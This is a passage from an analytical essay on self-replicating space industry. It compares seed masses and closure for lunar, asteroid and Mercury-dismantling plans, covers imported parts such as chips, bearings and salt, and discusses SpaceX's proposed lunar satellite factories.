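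They are most optimistic about growth after the industry is finished. They have it tripling every year until it uses more energy than the United States, and continuing to triple after that. It would double in under eight months, while Binder calculates a doubling time of about a year for a fully automated economy on Earth with every supplier in place. The 12-tonne figure doesn't depend on this later growth, but the claim that a small seed soon leads to an enormous industry does.

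### A seed for an asteroid

*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) proposes an even lighter seed. A single rocket would carry 8.6 tonnes of equipment to Atira, an asteroid about five kilometres long whose orbit lies entirely inside Earth's. Twelve years later, the asteroid would have become the frame of a rotating space station almost five kilometres across, with room for more than 700,000 people.

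The seed contains a base station, four robots that Jensen calls spiders, and electronic control units for 3,000 more. Spiders make the bodies of new spiders from asteroid rock and plug in the control units from Earth. They also build about 23,500 simpler machines, such as trucks, rock crushers and solar furnaces. These machines have clockwork controls and Stirling engines, which run on external heat. The control units weigh only 2.1 tonnes in total. The heaviest item in the seed is the set of tools and attachments, at 3.1 tonnes.

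This arrangement makes early growth very quick. In one of Jensen's simulations, four spiders become about 100 in six weeks, a doubling time of roughly nine days. But the spiders can multiply only until the control units run out. The industry makes no chips or solar cells and cannot build another industry like itself. Jensen acknowledges this, as the aim is to build one station for later settlers to finish. By the usual definition of closure, the parts the industry cannot make still count as imports, even though they are all launched with the seed.

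Jensen's simulations also show that the seed could do little without the simpler machines. At seven tiles an hour, the base station would need more than four million years to supply the 2.6 billion cubic metres of material for the space station. To finish in 12 years, the industry has to average more than 350,000 times that rate. Most of the machines meant to achieve this exist only as rough designs, and Jensen acknowledges that dust, waste heat and lubrication in a vacuum still need work.

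The list of equipment may also be too short. Jensen's production estimates give each spider eight solar cells, but the seed carries only 6,000 cells for 3,000 spiders. Unless the two figures refer to cells of different sizes, the seed needs another 18,000. At the listed mass, they would add 2.7 tonnes, nearly a third of the total. Jensen hopes to reduce the seed to eight tonnes, but a mission that must run for 12 years without a delivery would more likely have to add spares.

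Dave Dietzler proposes a less ambitious lunar "industrial seed", described in the National Space Society's *New in the NSS Space Settlement Journal*. Its equipment would produce materials on the Moon to supply growing bases and eventually settlements and solar power satellites. Dietzler wants planners to list the actual cargoes and propellant to work out what a lunar mine would cost. That is the right method, but the abstract gives no total mass, closure or growth time.

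### Why the totals differ

| Design | Mass from Earth | Site | Closure | Labour | Time and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA summer study, 1980 | 100 tonnes (range 63–146) | Moon | 100% intended, 90–95% as a cheaper option | Autonomous robots, or robots with help from Earth | Doubles every working year, or two calendar years |
| Successive generations, slow growth | 12 tonnes | Moon, near a pole | Rises to 100% | Operators on Earth, later autonomous robots | About 20 years, ending with 156 tonnes |
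| Successive generations, fast growth | 41 tonnes | Moon, near a pole | Rises to 100% | Operators on Earth, later autonomous robots | Generations two years apart, ending with up to 40,000 tonnes |
| Dietzler's industrial seed | No figure | Moon | No figure | Not specified | No figure |
| Asteroid station | 8.6 tonnes | Atira | No later imports, but cannot make chips or solar cells | Autonomous robots | 12 years, ending with one station frame |

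The two lunar designs are most fairly compared by their first sets of machines, which weigh 100 tonnes in the 1980 design and 7.7 tonnes in the newer one. Metzger and colleagues attribute much of the reduction to three decades of progress, citing excavators as an example. Their five excavators weigh about a tenth as much as the two mining robots of 1980, but together can dig only 100 kg of soil an hour, compared with about 460 kg for the older design. For the same digging rate, the newer machines would weigh about half as much as the 1980 robots, which also carry their loads up to 20 km.

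Much of the remaining difference comes from making cruder goods. The 1980 factory digs 40 kg of soil for every kilogram of machinery because it has to extract 18 elements in fairly pure form. The first set in the later design digs 5 kg. In that range, the 1980 calculation gives a little over 90% closure, which is consistent with a plan to import the electronics and make the rest. The later design also uses only about 58 megajoules of electricity per kilogram of product, plus some heat from solar concentrators, compared with about 540 for the 1980 factory.

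The lighter machines would also have to produce much more for their weight. In a calendar year, the 1980 factory makes half its own mass, while Metzger's later set makes more than three times its own. If Metzger's machines were only as productive for their weight as those of 1980, a crude copy of the first set would take almost five years instead of nine months. Some of this difference must be due to simpler products and better sunlight. The rest is assumed, and nobody has run this equipment on the Moon for even a month.

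Crude construction also makes closure look better than it is. Electronics are 5% of the first set's mass. If the industry builds the same machines from poor alloys and they weigh 2.5 times as much, the share falls to about 2%, but Earth still has to send the same electronics. When two designs are equally productive, imports per unit of output are a better guide than the imported share of mass.

Whether people or computers control the robots makes little difference to the seed's mass. The central computer was only about 2% of the 1980 factory, even with the hardware of the time, and a description of the entire factory took 272 gigabits, which would now fit on a memory card. Operators on Earth add nothing to the launch mass. The choice depends on distance, since operators on Earth can practically control robots on the Moon but not on an asteroid where each reply takes minutes. Jensen's robots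 therefore have to be autonomous from the first day, while a lunar seed can start with less capable ones.

Jensen also suggests that the lunar designs are heavier because they included support for astronauts. But neither design's equipment list includes living quarters or life support, although Metzger and colleagues would like to have people nearby in the early years.

### What engineers have demonstrated

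No one has built a complete seed, only separate machines. NASA engineers tested small plants that extract oxygen from soil on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, in 2008 and 2010, and they have run prototype excavators in the field. Around the time of the 1980 study, researchers used an electric field to separate minerals from imitation lunar soil. Lunar plants for the full range of metals, plastics and electronics had not reached the same stage when Metzger and colleagues wrote.

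Machines that copy themselves exist in a limited sense. Freitas and Zachary mention simple mechanical devices from the 1950s that could assemble copies from specially prepared pieces, and a Japanese plant, due to open in November 1980, where industrial robots would help to make other industrial robots under about 100 supervisors. Both rely on ready-made parts, as did the machine von Neumann imagined floating in a sea of spare parts. The lunar factory is difficult because it has to start from rock.

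The 1980 team recommended starting work at once on a small laboratory machine that could replicate, then making it more capable in stages. We would learn more about seed mass from a working version that started with imitation lunar soil than from another spreadsheet estimate, because its builders could weigh the machines and the parts they had to bring in, and time how long a copy took.

Robots have developed in an order the designers did not expect. Metzger and colleagues relied on a forecast that by 2030 robots would learn physical tasks by trial and error, about as well as a mouse, and that by 2050 they would reason abstractly. In 2026 AI already reasons abstractly at a very high level, while humanoid robots can do some repetitive factory work but have not yet assembled and maintained a chemical plant without people.

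### SpaceX's lunar satellite factories

SpaceX has the largest current plan for industry on the Moon. Musk described it in February 2026, in the blog post announcing SpaceX's purchase of the AI company xAI, and discussed it again on the August call with investors. Robots would do much of the work in lunar factories that make Starmind satellites, which carry AI computers, and a mass driver would launch the satellites into space. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*, reports that SpaceX first wants a million of these satellites in Earth orbit.

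Musk gave investors no details about the robots and no date beyond "faster than you think", as quoted by Kovac. Wall presumes the robots will be Optimus humanoids from Tesla, Musk's car company. On the call, Musk described making solar panels and radiators on the Moon, and claimed this could eventually expand the "intelligence launched to space" to a thousand or even a million times the economy of Earth, though it is not clear how anyone would measure intelligence against an economy.

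Patrick Suermann, who teaches construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that manufacturing on the Moon isn't a ludicrous idea, because launching from there takes less fuel. Propellant is a small part of today's launch costs, though Suermann calls it the most expensive part. The Moon's shallow gravity well is still an advantage.

SpaceX does not appear to have published a seed mass, closure or doubling time for the factories. The closest it has come to a figure is Musk's promise to "land a lot of tonnage on the moon". Osmonbekov presents lunar industry as SpaceX's long-term aim, separate from NASA's plan for a base, so the cargo that NASA pays for may include little of what a factory needs.

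Making AI satellites also makes the plan harder than the older designs, whose factories mainly had to copy their own machinery and could in time become self-sufficient. Every AI satellite needs advanced chips, so without a chip plant the factory would still need imports after it stopped growing. A million satellites at 1.7 tonnes each, the upper estimate for a Starlink V3, would require 85,000 tonnes of imports if 5% of their mass came from Earth, not counting the seed itself. That is 850 times the mass of the 1980 factory.

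## Parts that must keep coming from Earth

Chips are the best-known import in plans for lunar industry, but a factory on the Moon could also stop because it lacked a bearing, a magnet or some salt. A 2.2-tonne mining robot cannot dig if it is missing a 200-gram bearing, even though the other 99.99% of its mass is in place.

### Kinds of closure

Closure by part type counts the kinds of part a factory can make, regardless of their weight. It tends to be lower than closure by mass, because a machine's light controls contain many more kinds of part than its heavy frame. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) gives the example of RepRap, a 3D printer that can print many of its own plastic parts but cannot make its threaded rods, bolts, bearings, wiring, motors or control boards.

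Freitas and Zachary explain why the last gaps are so hard to fill. When a designer finds a part that the factory can't make, the obvious answer is to add a machine that makes it. But that machine has parts of its own, and some of those will also be new to the factory. Suppose that a design starts with n kinds of part and that each kind adds k further kinds on average. The full list then contains

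n × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = n/(1 − k)

kinds of part, as long as k is below one. A list that starts with 1,000 kinds grows to 2,000 if k is 0.5, to 10,000 if k is 0.9 and to 100,000 if k is 0.99. If k reaches one, the list never ends. A steel beam adds almost nothing, since the furnace that casts other beams can cast it too. A chip adds hundreds of machines and chemicals, most of which the factory needs for nothing else.

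Freitas and Zachary also ask whether the factory can make enough of each part and do so fast enough. A factory that produces only half the bearings it needs has to import the rest or grow at half speed.

Energy closure means that the factory can build and run its own power supply. Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has sketched a lunar factory of about ten tonnes and assumes that aluminium would take the most energy to produce, at 350 megajoules of heat per kilogram. At that rate, a megawatt of heat would produce ten tonnes of aluminium in 40 days. Ellery concludes that three to six months is a conservative estimate for the factory to copy itself, but the calculation covers only energy, not the time needed to make the difficult parts. Ellery's proposed lens, 27 metres on each side, would also collect only about a megawatt of sunlight. At the 15% conversion efficiency Ellery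 quotes, it would yield about 150 kilowatts of electricity, not the megawatt Ellery expects.

Larger lenses would collect more sunlight, but they wouldn't work during the lunar night. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) suggests that nuclear reactors like Britain's early Magnox design could be built from lunar material. But Magnox reactors had large cores of graphite, a form of carbon, and carbon is scarce on the Moon.

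Information closure is the easiest kind to do without, because people can send instructions by radio. According to Freitas and Merkle, participants in workshops at O'Neill's Space Studies Institute around 1980 concluded that full autonomy would be uneconomical when people on Earth could control most of the work. They thought only repair would need a person on site.

### Computer chips

Chips control motors, process sensor readings and run the factory's software. The plan by Metzger and colleagues implies that chips make up, by mass, about a tenth of the electronics and 0.5% of the machinery, or 5 kg per tonne.

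Making computer chips takes an enormous amount of equipment. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical plant has 1,200 production tools, each costing millions of dollars, and 1,500 pieces of supporting equipment. The plant costs about $10 billion, and 6,000 construction workers take three to five years to build it. Semiconductor Digest describes larger plants with 40,000 square metres of cleanroom and 2,000 tools, which average 50 connections each for power, gases, liquids and the like.

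A single chipmaking tool can outweigh the entire factory proposed in NASA's 1980 study. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, weigh more than 150 tonnes each. Intel needed 43 freight containers to bring one to Oregon. Landing one on the Moon with a single hydrogen-fuelled stage would require about 825 tonnes in low Earth orbit, or 30% of the mass launched to orbit worldwide in 2025. If the 1,200 tools in a typical chip plant averaged ten tonnes each, which is a guess, they would weigh 12,000 tonnes, not counting the building or supporting equipment.

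A chip plant also needs suppliers. Making chips typically takes as many as 300 inputs, including raw wafers, special chemicals and gases, according to an industry report quoted by Tom's Hardware. CSIS's *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain* counts more than 500 stages in the process, which take four to six months, and says no country can make every type of chip a modern economy requires on its own. Lunar industry could manage with far fewer types, but each would still need most of those stages.

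A chip plant on the Moon would still need sealed rooms. The Moon's vacuum is free and has no air to carry dust, but lunar dust is abrasive and clings to surfaces, and many stages of chipmaking use liquids and gases. On Earth, the most advanced cleanrooms allow at most ten particles per cubic metre of air, and Quartz (2026) reports that air handling, exhaust and ultra-pure water account for nearly two thirds of the cost of the building. To build dust-free laboratories on the Moon, Metzger and colleagues set aside 80 tonnes of locally made construction equipment and ten tonnes of metal reinforcement. The equipment alone weighs ten times as much as their first shipment from Earth.

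A start-up called Besxar wants to use the vacuum of space to make very pure wafers and bring them back to Earth. Spaceflight Now's *Semiconductor manufacturing test bed flies alongside Starlink satellites on Falcon 9 launch* (2026) reports that a Falcon 9 booster carried two of its containers, each the size of a microwave oven, on a short suborbital flight on 5 July 2026. They reached about 114 km, according to Semiconductor Today's *Besxar completes inaugural flight with SpaceX*. The flight tested whether the containers could let in vacuum, keep out contamination and protect wafers brought from Earth during the landing. It made no new semiconductor material. Compound Semiconductor's *Besxar completes first Space flight* (2026) reports that the containers did all three, with no visible damage to the wafers, although one had trouble recording data. Besxar has booked 12 flights. Even if it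 succeeded completely, it would supply only the wafer, and the 500 stages of chipmaking would still have to follow.

### Older chips, or none

Most machines in a lunar factory could work with very simple chips. The computer that guided Apollo astronauts to the Moon used about 2,800 of them, most with two logic gates, and weighed 32 kg. Metzger and colleagues plan on chips that are more modern than Apollo's but still crude, with fewer transistors than those from Earth. Lunar industry would make them using basic lithography machines, which it would build around imported chips. A single laboratory could supply every site on the Moon.

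Crude chips could run pumps, furnaces and motors, but not the AI that directs the robots. Either advanced processors would have to keep coming from Earth, or the AI would have to stay on Earth and direct the robots by radio.

Ellery (2024), in *Bio-Inspired Strategies Are Adaptable to Sensors Manufactured on the Moon*, rules out lithography on the Moon and favours vacuum tubes. Vacuum tubes tolerate radiation better than chips, and light-sensitive ones could serve as the pixels of a crude camera. Because the camera's resolution would be poor, Ellery proposes that a robot move it in small steps to pick out detail, and that the robot navigate by the apparent motion of the scene, as insects do.

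Vacuum tubes would raise closure, but they are heavy and use a lot of power. ENIAC, an American computer finished in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes, weighed 27 tonnes and used 150 kilowatts. The whole first set of machines in Metzger's plan weighs 7.7 tonnes and uses 64 kilowatts. Smaller tubes would help, but a few grams of imported silicon would still do far more computing. Jensen leaves electronics out of the simplest asteroid machines because gears, springs and cams need neither very pure materials nor micrometre precision. Mechanical control of this kind works for a machine that repeats a few movements, such as a rock crusher.

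### Motors, magnets and bearings

Nearly every moving machine in a factory needs an electric motor, and Ellery's group has tried to print one. A rotor core made of plastic filled with iron particles worked, but a version with silicon steel performed worse because it was heavier. The first printed stator, the fixed part around the rotor, was too bulky, so the group switched to strong neodymium magnets printed at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

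The motor's wiring was harder to make. Coils printed from plastic containing copper particles carried small currents but melted at the currents a motor needs. Heating the coils to fuse the copper would have ruined the plastic underneath. Etched copper foil worked in a flat "pancake" motor. When Ellery wrote in 2020, the group was still struggling to wind the foil into an ordinary motor and had not finished a fully printed motor. All the materials came from suppliers on Earth.

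Copper is scarce on the Moon. Aluminium is plentiful and could replace it, though an aluminium wire conducts only about 60% as well as a copper wire of the same thickness. Ellery notes that one region of the Moon contains rare earths, the group of metals that includes neodymium, at concentrations similar to those on Earth, but that region is on the near side, far from the polar ice. Some motors need no permanent magnets, but they rely on electronics to switch the current at the right moments, and those electronics would have to be imported instead.

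Bearings let shafts turn with little friction. The balls in a good one are round to within about 0.0001 mm, while the printers Ellery describes lay down material in layers mostly 0.05 to 0.1 mm thick. To make them, a factory would therefore need grinding and polishing machines, hard steel and instruments to check the result. Plain metal sleeves are much easier to make, but they waste more power and wear faster. Because bearings wear out, a factory that imported them would need a steady supply even after it stopped growing.

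According to Ellery, planners of the 1980 factory thought that electronics, motors, ball bearings and precision instruments might make up about a tenth of its inventory. If that tenth is by mass and electronics account for half of it, as in Metzger's first set, the other three make up about 5% of the total mass. Most of that is probably motors, and bearings are unlikely to exceed 1% of the total.

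### Lubricants, plastics and salt

Ordinary oils evaporate in a vacuum, so spacecraft use special oils that evaporate very slowly, or dry films such as molybdenum disulphide. Lubricants would probably make up well under 1% of a factory's mass, so importing them should be easy. Silicone oil is the lubricant most likely to be made locally, though it protects steel sliding on steel rather poorly.

A factory needs larger amounts of plastics and rubbers, perhaps a few percent of its mass, for seals, hoses and insulation. Plastics and rubbers are hard to make on the Moon because carbon makes up only about 0.01% of lunar soil. Ellery therefore considers ordinary plastics impractical and proposes silicone, whose molecules have a backbone of silicon and oxygen. The common kind is 32% carbon by mass, compared with 86% for polyethylene. Even if a plant recovered all the carbon, a kilogram of silicone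 would require 3.2 tonnes of soil and a kilogram of polyethylene 8.6 tonnes. Metzger and colleagues are more hopeful about ordinary plastics because they would put the factory near the poles, where the ice contains carbon compounds.

Salt could be a heavier import than chips. Ellery would extract metals by electrolysis in molten calcium chloride and would bring the chlorine from Earth as table salt. The factory would recycle the chlorine, so Ellery counts it as a reagent that the process does not consume. That is reasonable for a factory of fixed size, but a growing industry needs a new bath for every new factory, however carefully it recycles the old ones. One tonne of calcium chloride contains about 640 kg of chlorine, as much as 32,000 tonnes of lunar soil would contain at the concentration the 1980 team assumed. If every ten-tonne factory needed a tonne of calcium chloride, chlorine would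 make up more than 6% of its mass. Ellery sees an advantage in this dependence, since people on Earth could stop the machines from reproducing by withholding salt.

### Tests with simulated lunar soil

The same molten-salt process has produced the best laboratory result for oxygen. In 2019 researchers at the University of Glasgow and their partners used it on simulated lunar soil and removed 96% of the oxygen in 50 hours, three quarters of it in the first 15. This left a powder of mixed metals. Ellery expects such mixtures to be of little use except in structures, so making good wire or magnetic steel would require separating the minerals first, with acid that also contains chlorine.

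In 2023 Blue Origin announced that it had made solar cells and aluminium wire from simulated lunar soil. Its reactor melts the soil and passes a current through it to separate iron, silicon and aluminium. The company reported that the silicon was more than 99.999% pure, which is enough for solar cells. Chips usually need silicon that is at least 99.9999999% pure, so Blue Origin's could contain up to 10,000 times the impurity they allow.

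In 2025 a group led by the University of Potsdam melted simulated lunar soil into glass and coated it with a thin layer of perovskite, the light-absorbing crystal in Binder's panels. The cells turned about 10% of the light into electricity, which is low for spacecraft. But the glass is nearly all of the mass, and the group calculated that making it on the Moon would cut the material sent from Earth by about 99%. That is about 99% closure by mass, but production would still stop without perovskite from Earth.

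### How long light imports stay cheap

In 1990 O'Neill argued against trying to make everything in space, because many components are "complex but light in weight and therefore inexpensive to lift from the Earth" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle). He thought factories should copy only their heavy, repetitive parts. He proposed a seed of less than 50 tonnes that would double seven times, as quickly as every two months, and could then turn about 100,000 tonnes of lunar material a year into finished structures.

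By these estimates, O'Neill was mostly right at that scale. Seven doublings of 50 tonnes give 6,400 tonnes of machinery. Studies from the 1970s found that lunar material could supply 90 to 96% of the mass in specific manufacturing projects. At those shares, the new machinery would need 250 to 640 tonnes from Earth. Delivering each tonne takes 5.5 tonnes in low Earth orbit, so the total there would be 1,400 to 3,500 tonnes, or between half and 1.3 times what the world launched in 2025. That would be expensive but possible. The finished structures are a bigger problem. If they needed the same share of imported parts as the machinery, they would take 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes of parts from Earth every year for as long as production continued.

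Metzger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because the industry they describe keeps growing. If it starts at 40,000 tonnes and triples every year, and chips make up 0.5% of the new machinery, it needs 400 tonnes of chips in the first year, 32,000 tonnes in the fifth and nearly eight million in the tenth.

O'Neill's argument therefore holds for an industry that grows to a useful size and then levels off. Delivering 10,000 tonnes of chips a year would support two million tonnes of new machinery a year, a very large lunar industry by present standards. The argument fails for an industry meant to keep doubling, because keeping the imported parts light allows only a few more doublings before the industry reaches the import limit derived earlier.

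### A satellite with imported chips

An AI satellite built on the Moon is a good test of how much must keep coming from Earth, since its most important parts are the hardest to make there. If 4 to 10% of its mass came from Earth, each tonne of satellite would need 40 to 100 kg of imports.

Importing only chips would greatly reduce that. Suppose a one-tonne satellite carries 100 one-kilowatt processors. Packaged and ready to mount on a circuit board, the processors might weigh 50 to 100 grams each, or 5 to 10 kg for all 100. The silicon itself, including memory, would weigh about five grams per processor, or half a kilogram per tonne of satellite. Sending bare silicon would require the lunar factory to package and test the chips, which is delicate work but much simpler than making them.

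The table accounts for transporting the imports to the Moon with two of the ratios worked out earlier, 5.5 to one for a single hydrogen stage and ten to one for a cargo Starship with nine tankers.

| Imported for each tonne of satellite | Mass delivered to the Moon | In low Earth orbit at 5.5 to one | In low Earth orbit at ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hard-to-make parts | 40–100 kg | 220–550 kg | 400–1,000 kg |
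| Packaged processors | 5–10 kg | 28–55 kg | 50–100 kg |
| Bare silicon | 0.5 kg | 3 kg | 5 kg |

Launching a complete satellite from Earth would put 1,000 kg into low Earth orbit. At the highest value in the first row, building it on the Moon and bringing it back to Earth orbit would save no upmass, even without counting the mass launched to set up the lunar factory. If only packaged processors were imported, it would save at least 90%. The heavier imported parts could also go straight to Earth orbit. A mass driver could send empty satellite frames from the Moon towards Earth, and robots in orbit could fit the parts, so 100 kg of imports would need little more than 100 kg of upmass.

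The processors for the million 1.7-tonne satellites considered earlier would weigh 8,500 to 17,000 tonnes, or three to six times the mass launched in 2025. SpaceX could therefore build such a fleet on the Moon using only chips made on Earth, if it found local sources for nearly everything else.

### What capable AI could change

Much of the difficulty is design work. AI systems could search through far more designs than a human team could, looking for ones that use fewer kinds of parts and more local material. In the earlier formula, halving the number of new parts each part requires, from 0.9 to 0.45, would shorten the list from 10,000 kinds to about 1,800.

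AI could also do more of the building. In 2016, Metzger cited an estimate that the industries making computers, electrical equipment and machinery were already at least 85% automatable. Metzger and colleagues expected robots to eventually build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth. Better organisation alone might shorten construction a good deal, since Semiconductor Digest reports that a very large chip plant took about 20 months to build in Taiwan, while plants in the United States take 38.

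The equipment would still have to be built, and knowing how to make it is only part of the cost. Engineers on Earth already know how to make chips, but a study for the Semiconductor Industry Association found that giving each region of the world its own complete supply chain would take at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment. A lunar industry would begin without the roads, water, chemical works and machine shops that those regions have. AI could design a smaller plant for simpler chips, but the plant would still need chlorine and carbon, and lunar soil contains almost none of either.

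New processes also need physical trials. Ellery's printed coils conducted electricity and seemed to work, but they failed when the group ran a motor's current through them. A lunar factory would contain thousands of parts that could fail in similar ways. Engineers or AI systems would have to build and run many of them in vacuum and with real lunar dust to find out which ones fail.

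## Plans to take apart Mercury or the asteroids

"Eternity in Six Hours", by Armstrong and Sandberg, describes how to take Mercury apart in only a few pages. Its main argument is that a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy still within reach, which makes the absence of visible aliens more puzzling. Launching the probes takes a great deal of energy, so the paper first describes how to build a swarm of solar collectors. The six hours in the title are how long the finished swarm would have to run to launch one version of the probes.

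Armstrong and Sandberg use exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task that can be done. Their section on Mercury also draws on an unpublished analysis by Robert Bradbury. In the mailing-list post *SPACE*, Bradbury (1999) defended a figure of 11 days for taking the planet apart.

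### How the 31 years come about

The plan is a loop with five steps:

1. Solar panels covering one square kilometre of Mercury's surface supply the first power.
2. Machines dig up rock, and mass drivers throw it off the planet. A tenth of the power goes into this, at nine megajoules per kilogram.
3. The other nine tenths goes into breaking chemical bonds and refining, or is lost as heat.
4. Half of the material becomes solar collectors. Making them and putting them into orbit takes five years.
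5. The collectors gather sunlight and beam power back to Mercury, where it drives more mining. A third of the sunlight arrives as usable power.

The energy set aside for refining, 81 megajoules per kilogram mined, is reasonable. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, gives 80 megajoules per kilogram for a rudimentary way of making aluminium.

A short calculation shows how fast the loop grows. Sunlight at Mercury's distance averages about 9,000 watts per square metre, so one square kilometre of collectors delivers three gigawatts. The mass drivers get 300 megawatts of that and can launch 34 kg a second, or about a million tonnes a year. Half of this becomes collectors weighing 3.92 kg per square metre. Each square kilometre in service therefore pays for about 135 new ones a year, which start work five years later:

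dA/dt = 135 × A(t − 5)

Here A is the collector area and t is the time in years. No new collectors come into service for the first five years. By the end of the tenth year, the collectors cover about 670 square kilometres. Their area eventually grows by a factor of 2.7 a year, doubling every eight and a half months. Some online retellings give the five-year delay as the doubling time, which makes the planned growth look far slower than it is.

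In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, dismantling Mercury completely takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The equation above gives about 35 years if half the mined material becomes collectors and just under 32 if all of it does, so the simulation may have used a different fraction.

Retellings of the paper's result range from 30 to 36 years. The 30 is rounded down, and the 36 probably adds the five years that the last load of material needs to become working collectors. Sandberg's blog post *What kinds of grand futures are there?* gives about 40 years for the whole swarm. The video channel Kurzgesagt says in its source notes that a decade would be enough if each collector took a month to build, but with a one-month delay the equation gives less than two years. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumed delay, and the paper gives no design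 to support that assumption.

### What equipment the plan starts with

In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the first panels are "constructed on Mercury itself". The plan also needs mines, refineries, a mass driver, a receiver for the beamed power, and a factory that makes collectors. The paper doesn't count transporting this equipment from Earth, and the 31 years begin once everything is working.

Making the collectors alone could take enough machinery to put the seed near the top of the range. To keep up with three gigawatts, the factories must make about 530,000 tonnes of collectors a year. Factories that made their own weight in collectors every week would weigh about 10,000 tonnes. If they were only as productive for their weight as the first set of machines in Metzger's lunar plan, they would weigh about 165,000 tonnes, and if they were only as productive as the 1980 NASA factory, more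 than a million. Foil is simpler to make than machinery, so the lower end seems more likely. Even so, landing 10,000 tonnes on Mercury would take 120,000 tonnes in low Earth orbit with electric tugs, which need the least mass of the routes considered earlier.

A much smaller seed could build this equipment on site, but growing from 100 tonnes to 165,000 tonnes would take nearly 11 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would add nearly 11 years before the 31 years begin.

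The paper does give masses for the "replicator", a self-copying machine that each probe to another galaxy would carry. It would land on an asteroid and build whatever is needed. Armstrong and Sandberg use 30 grams as their model mass, reasoning from acorns and bacteria, and 500 tonnes as an upper limit, based on an interstellar probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980. A replicator that worked on an asteroid in another galaxy should presumably work on Mercury too. But the two masses differ by a factor of nearly 17 million, and the heavier machine would take 500 years to copy itself.

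The loop also includes only the time and material needed to build collectors, and leaves out what it would take to build more mines, refineries and mass drivers. Some of the planet's other half could go into this machinery, but the collectors also need much of it for the heat engines or solar cells on which their mirrors focus sunlight. Turning all of the other half into heat engines would provide about 1.3 kg of engine per kilowatt delivered, but by Shubov's figures a potassium-vapour turbine and its radiator weigh 10 to 29 kg per kilowatt. Solar cells could be light enough, but they are much harder to make from local rock.

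### The energy needed to lift a planet

Mercury's gravitational binding energy, the energy needed to move all of its material infinitely far apart, is about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits that much in 1.3 hours, but only about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight falls on Mercury, which would take more than 300,000 years to supply the same energy. Even perfectly efficient panels on the surface could not supply enough power to dismantle the planet in decades. Doing so would require collectors in orbit to gather sunlight that would otherwise miss Mercury and send the power to the planet.

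Energy also limits how fast a planet can be taken apart. According to *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, a star takes on the order of days to produce enough energy to pull apart a terrestrial planet. That limit applies once the collectors exist.

If the machines remove nearly all of Mercury in the last four years, they must lower its entire surface by an average of 1.7 km a day. They would launch about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ kg a second, compared with 34 kg a second at the start.

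A mass driver has to accelerate its load to Mercury's escape speed of 4.3 km per second. At 100 times Earth's gravity, that takes a track about nine kilometres long. If each track threw a tonne every second, Mercury would need some 2.6 trillion tracks, or one for every 29 square metres of ground. That many wouldn't fit, so each launcher would have to handle far larger loads, while the ground beneath it kept disappearing.

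Armstrong and Sandberg argue that such details matter little, because exponential growth finishes the swarm in a few cycles as long as the feedback loop works. That is a fair answer to doubts about an efficiency of one third or a delay of five years, but not to constraints that tighten as the industry grows, of which heat is the clearest example.

### How hot Mercury would get

Taking Mercury apart over 30 years requires an average of about 2 × 10²¹ watts for lifting alone. Suppose that heat equal to a tenth of this power ended up at the surface. The surface would then warm until it radiated heat away as fast as it arrived. For a body that radiates perfectly, the temperature T follows from

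P = σAT⁴

where P is the heat, A is the surface area and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Mercury has an area of 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres, so 2 × 10²⁰ watts gives about 2,600 K (kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero). Iron melts at about 1,800 K.

The heating would be worse under the actual plan, because most of the lifting happens at the end. When mining finished, the swarm would be supplying about 10²⁴ watts, a tenth of it to the mass drivers. If they lost only a tenth of their power as heat, the surface would reach roughly 7,000 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun.

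*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, an essay that examines this objection in detail, calculates that Mercury would reach 97,000 K if it received the Sun's entire output and all of it became heat. That overstates the problem for this plan, since fewer than 1% of the collectors would be working when the mining ended. More usefully, the essay also sets a maximum temperature for the machinery and calculates how long the job would then take. The table repeats this calculation for three values of the share of energy that becomes heat. The highest follows from Armstrong and Sandberg's split if all the refining happens on the surface.

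| Surface temperature | Heat radiated (watts) | Years if 90% of the power becomes heat | Years if 50% does | Years if 10% does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 120,000 | 13,000 | 1,500 |
| 2,000 K | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 7,600 | 840 | 93 |
| 3,000 K | 3 × 10²⁰ | 1,500 | 170 | 18 |
| 4,000 K | 1 × 10²¹ | 470 | 53 | 6 |

The planet's surface shrinks as it loses mass, which lengthens each of these times by two thirds. Tantalum hafnium carbide has about the highest melting point of any known material, at around 4,000 K. Magnets, motors and chips fail far below 1,000 K. Machines on the surface therefore seem unable to take the whole planet apart in 31 years, unless they waste very little energy or shed their heat in some other way.

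### Replies to the heat objection

Radiators could shed the extra heat. At 1,000 K, shedding 2 × 10²⁰ watts would take 47 times Mercury's present surface area. By Shubov's figures for space power plants, radiators weigh one to four kilograms per kilowatt of heat, so the total would be around a millionth of Mercury's mass. Placing the radiators would be harder than supplying that mass. Radiators that face each other reabsorb each other's heat, so they would have to be spread over a sphere around the planet with a radius of almost 17,000 km, nearly seven times Mercury's. They would also need a structure to hold them up and a way to carry the heat to them.

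Sinking the heat into the planet is less promising, because rock conducts so slowly that in 30 years the heat would get only about 40 metres down. If the heat could spread evenly through Mercury, 2 × 10²⁰ watts would raise the planet's temperature by only 38 K a year.

Some of the heat could leave with the cargo. Gravity weakens as the planet shrinks, so lifting the rock takes an average of about 5.5 megajoules per kilogram over the whole disassembly. A very efficient launcher that produced a tenth of that as waste heat would have to shed 0.55 megajoules per kilogram. Rock that left 1,000 K hotter than it started would carry away about 0.5 megajoules of this, but the machinery heating it would have to be even hotter than the rock.

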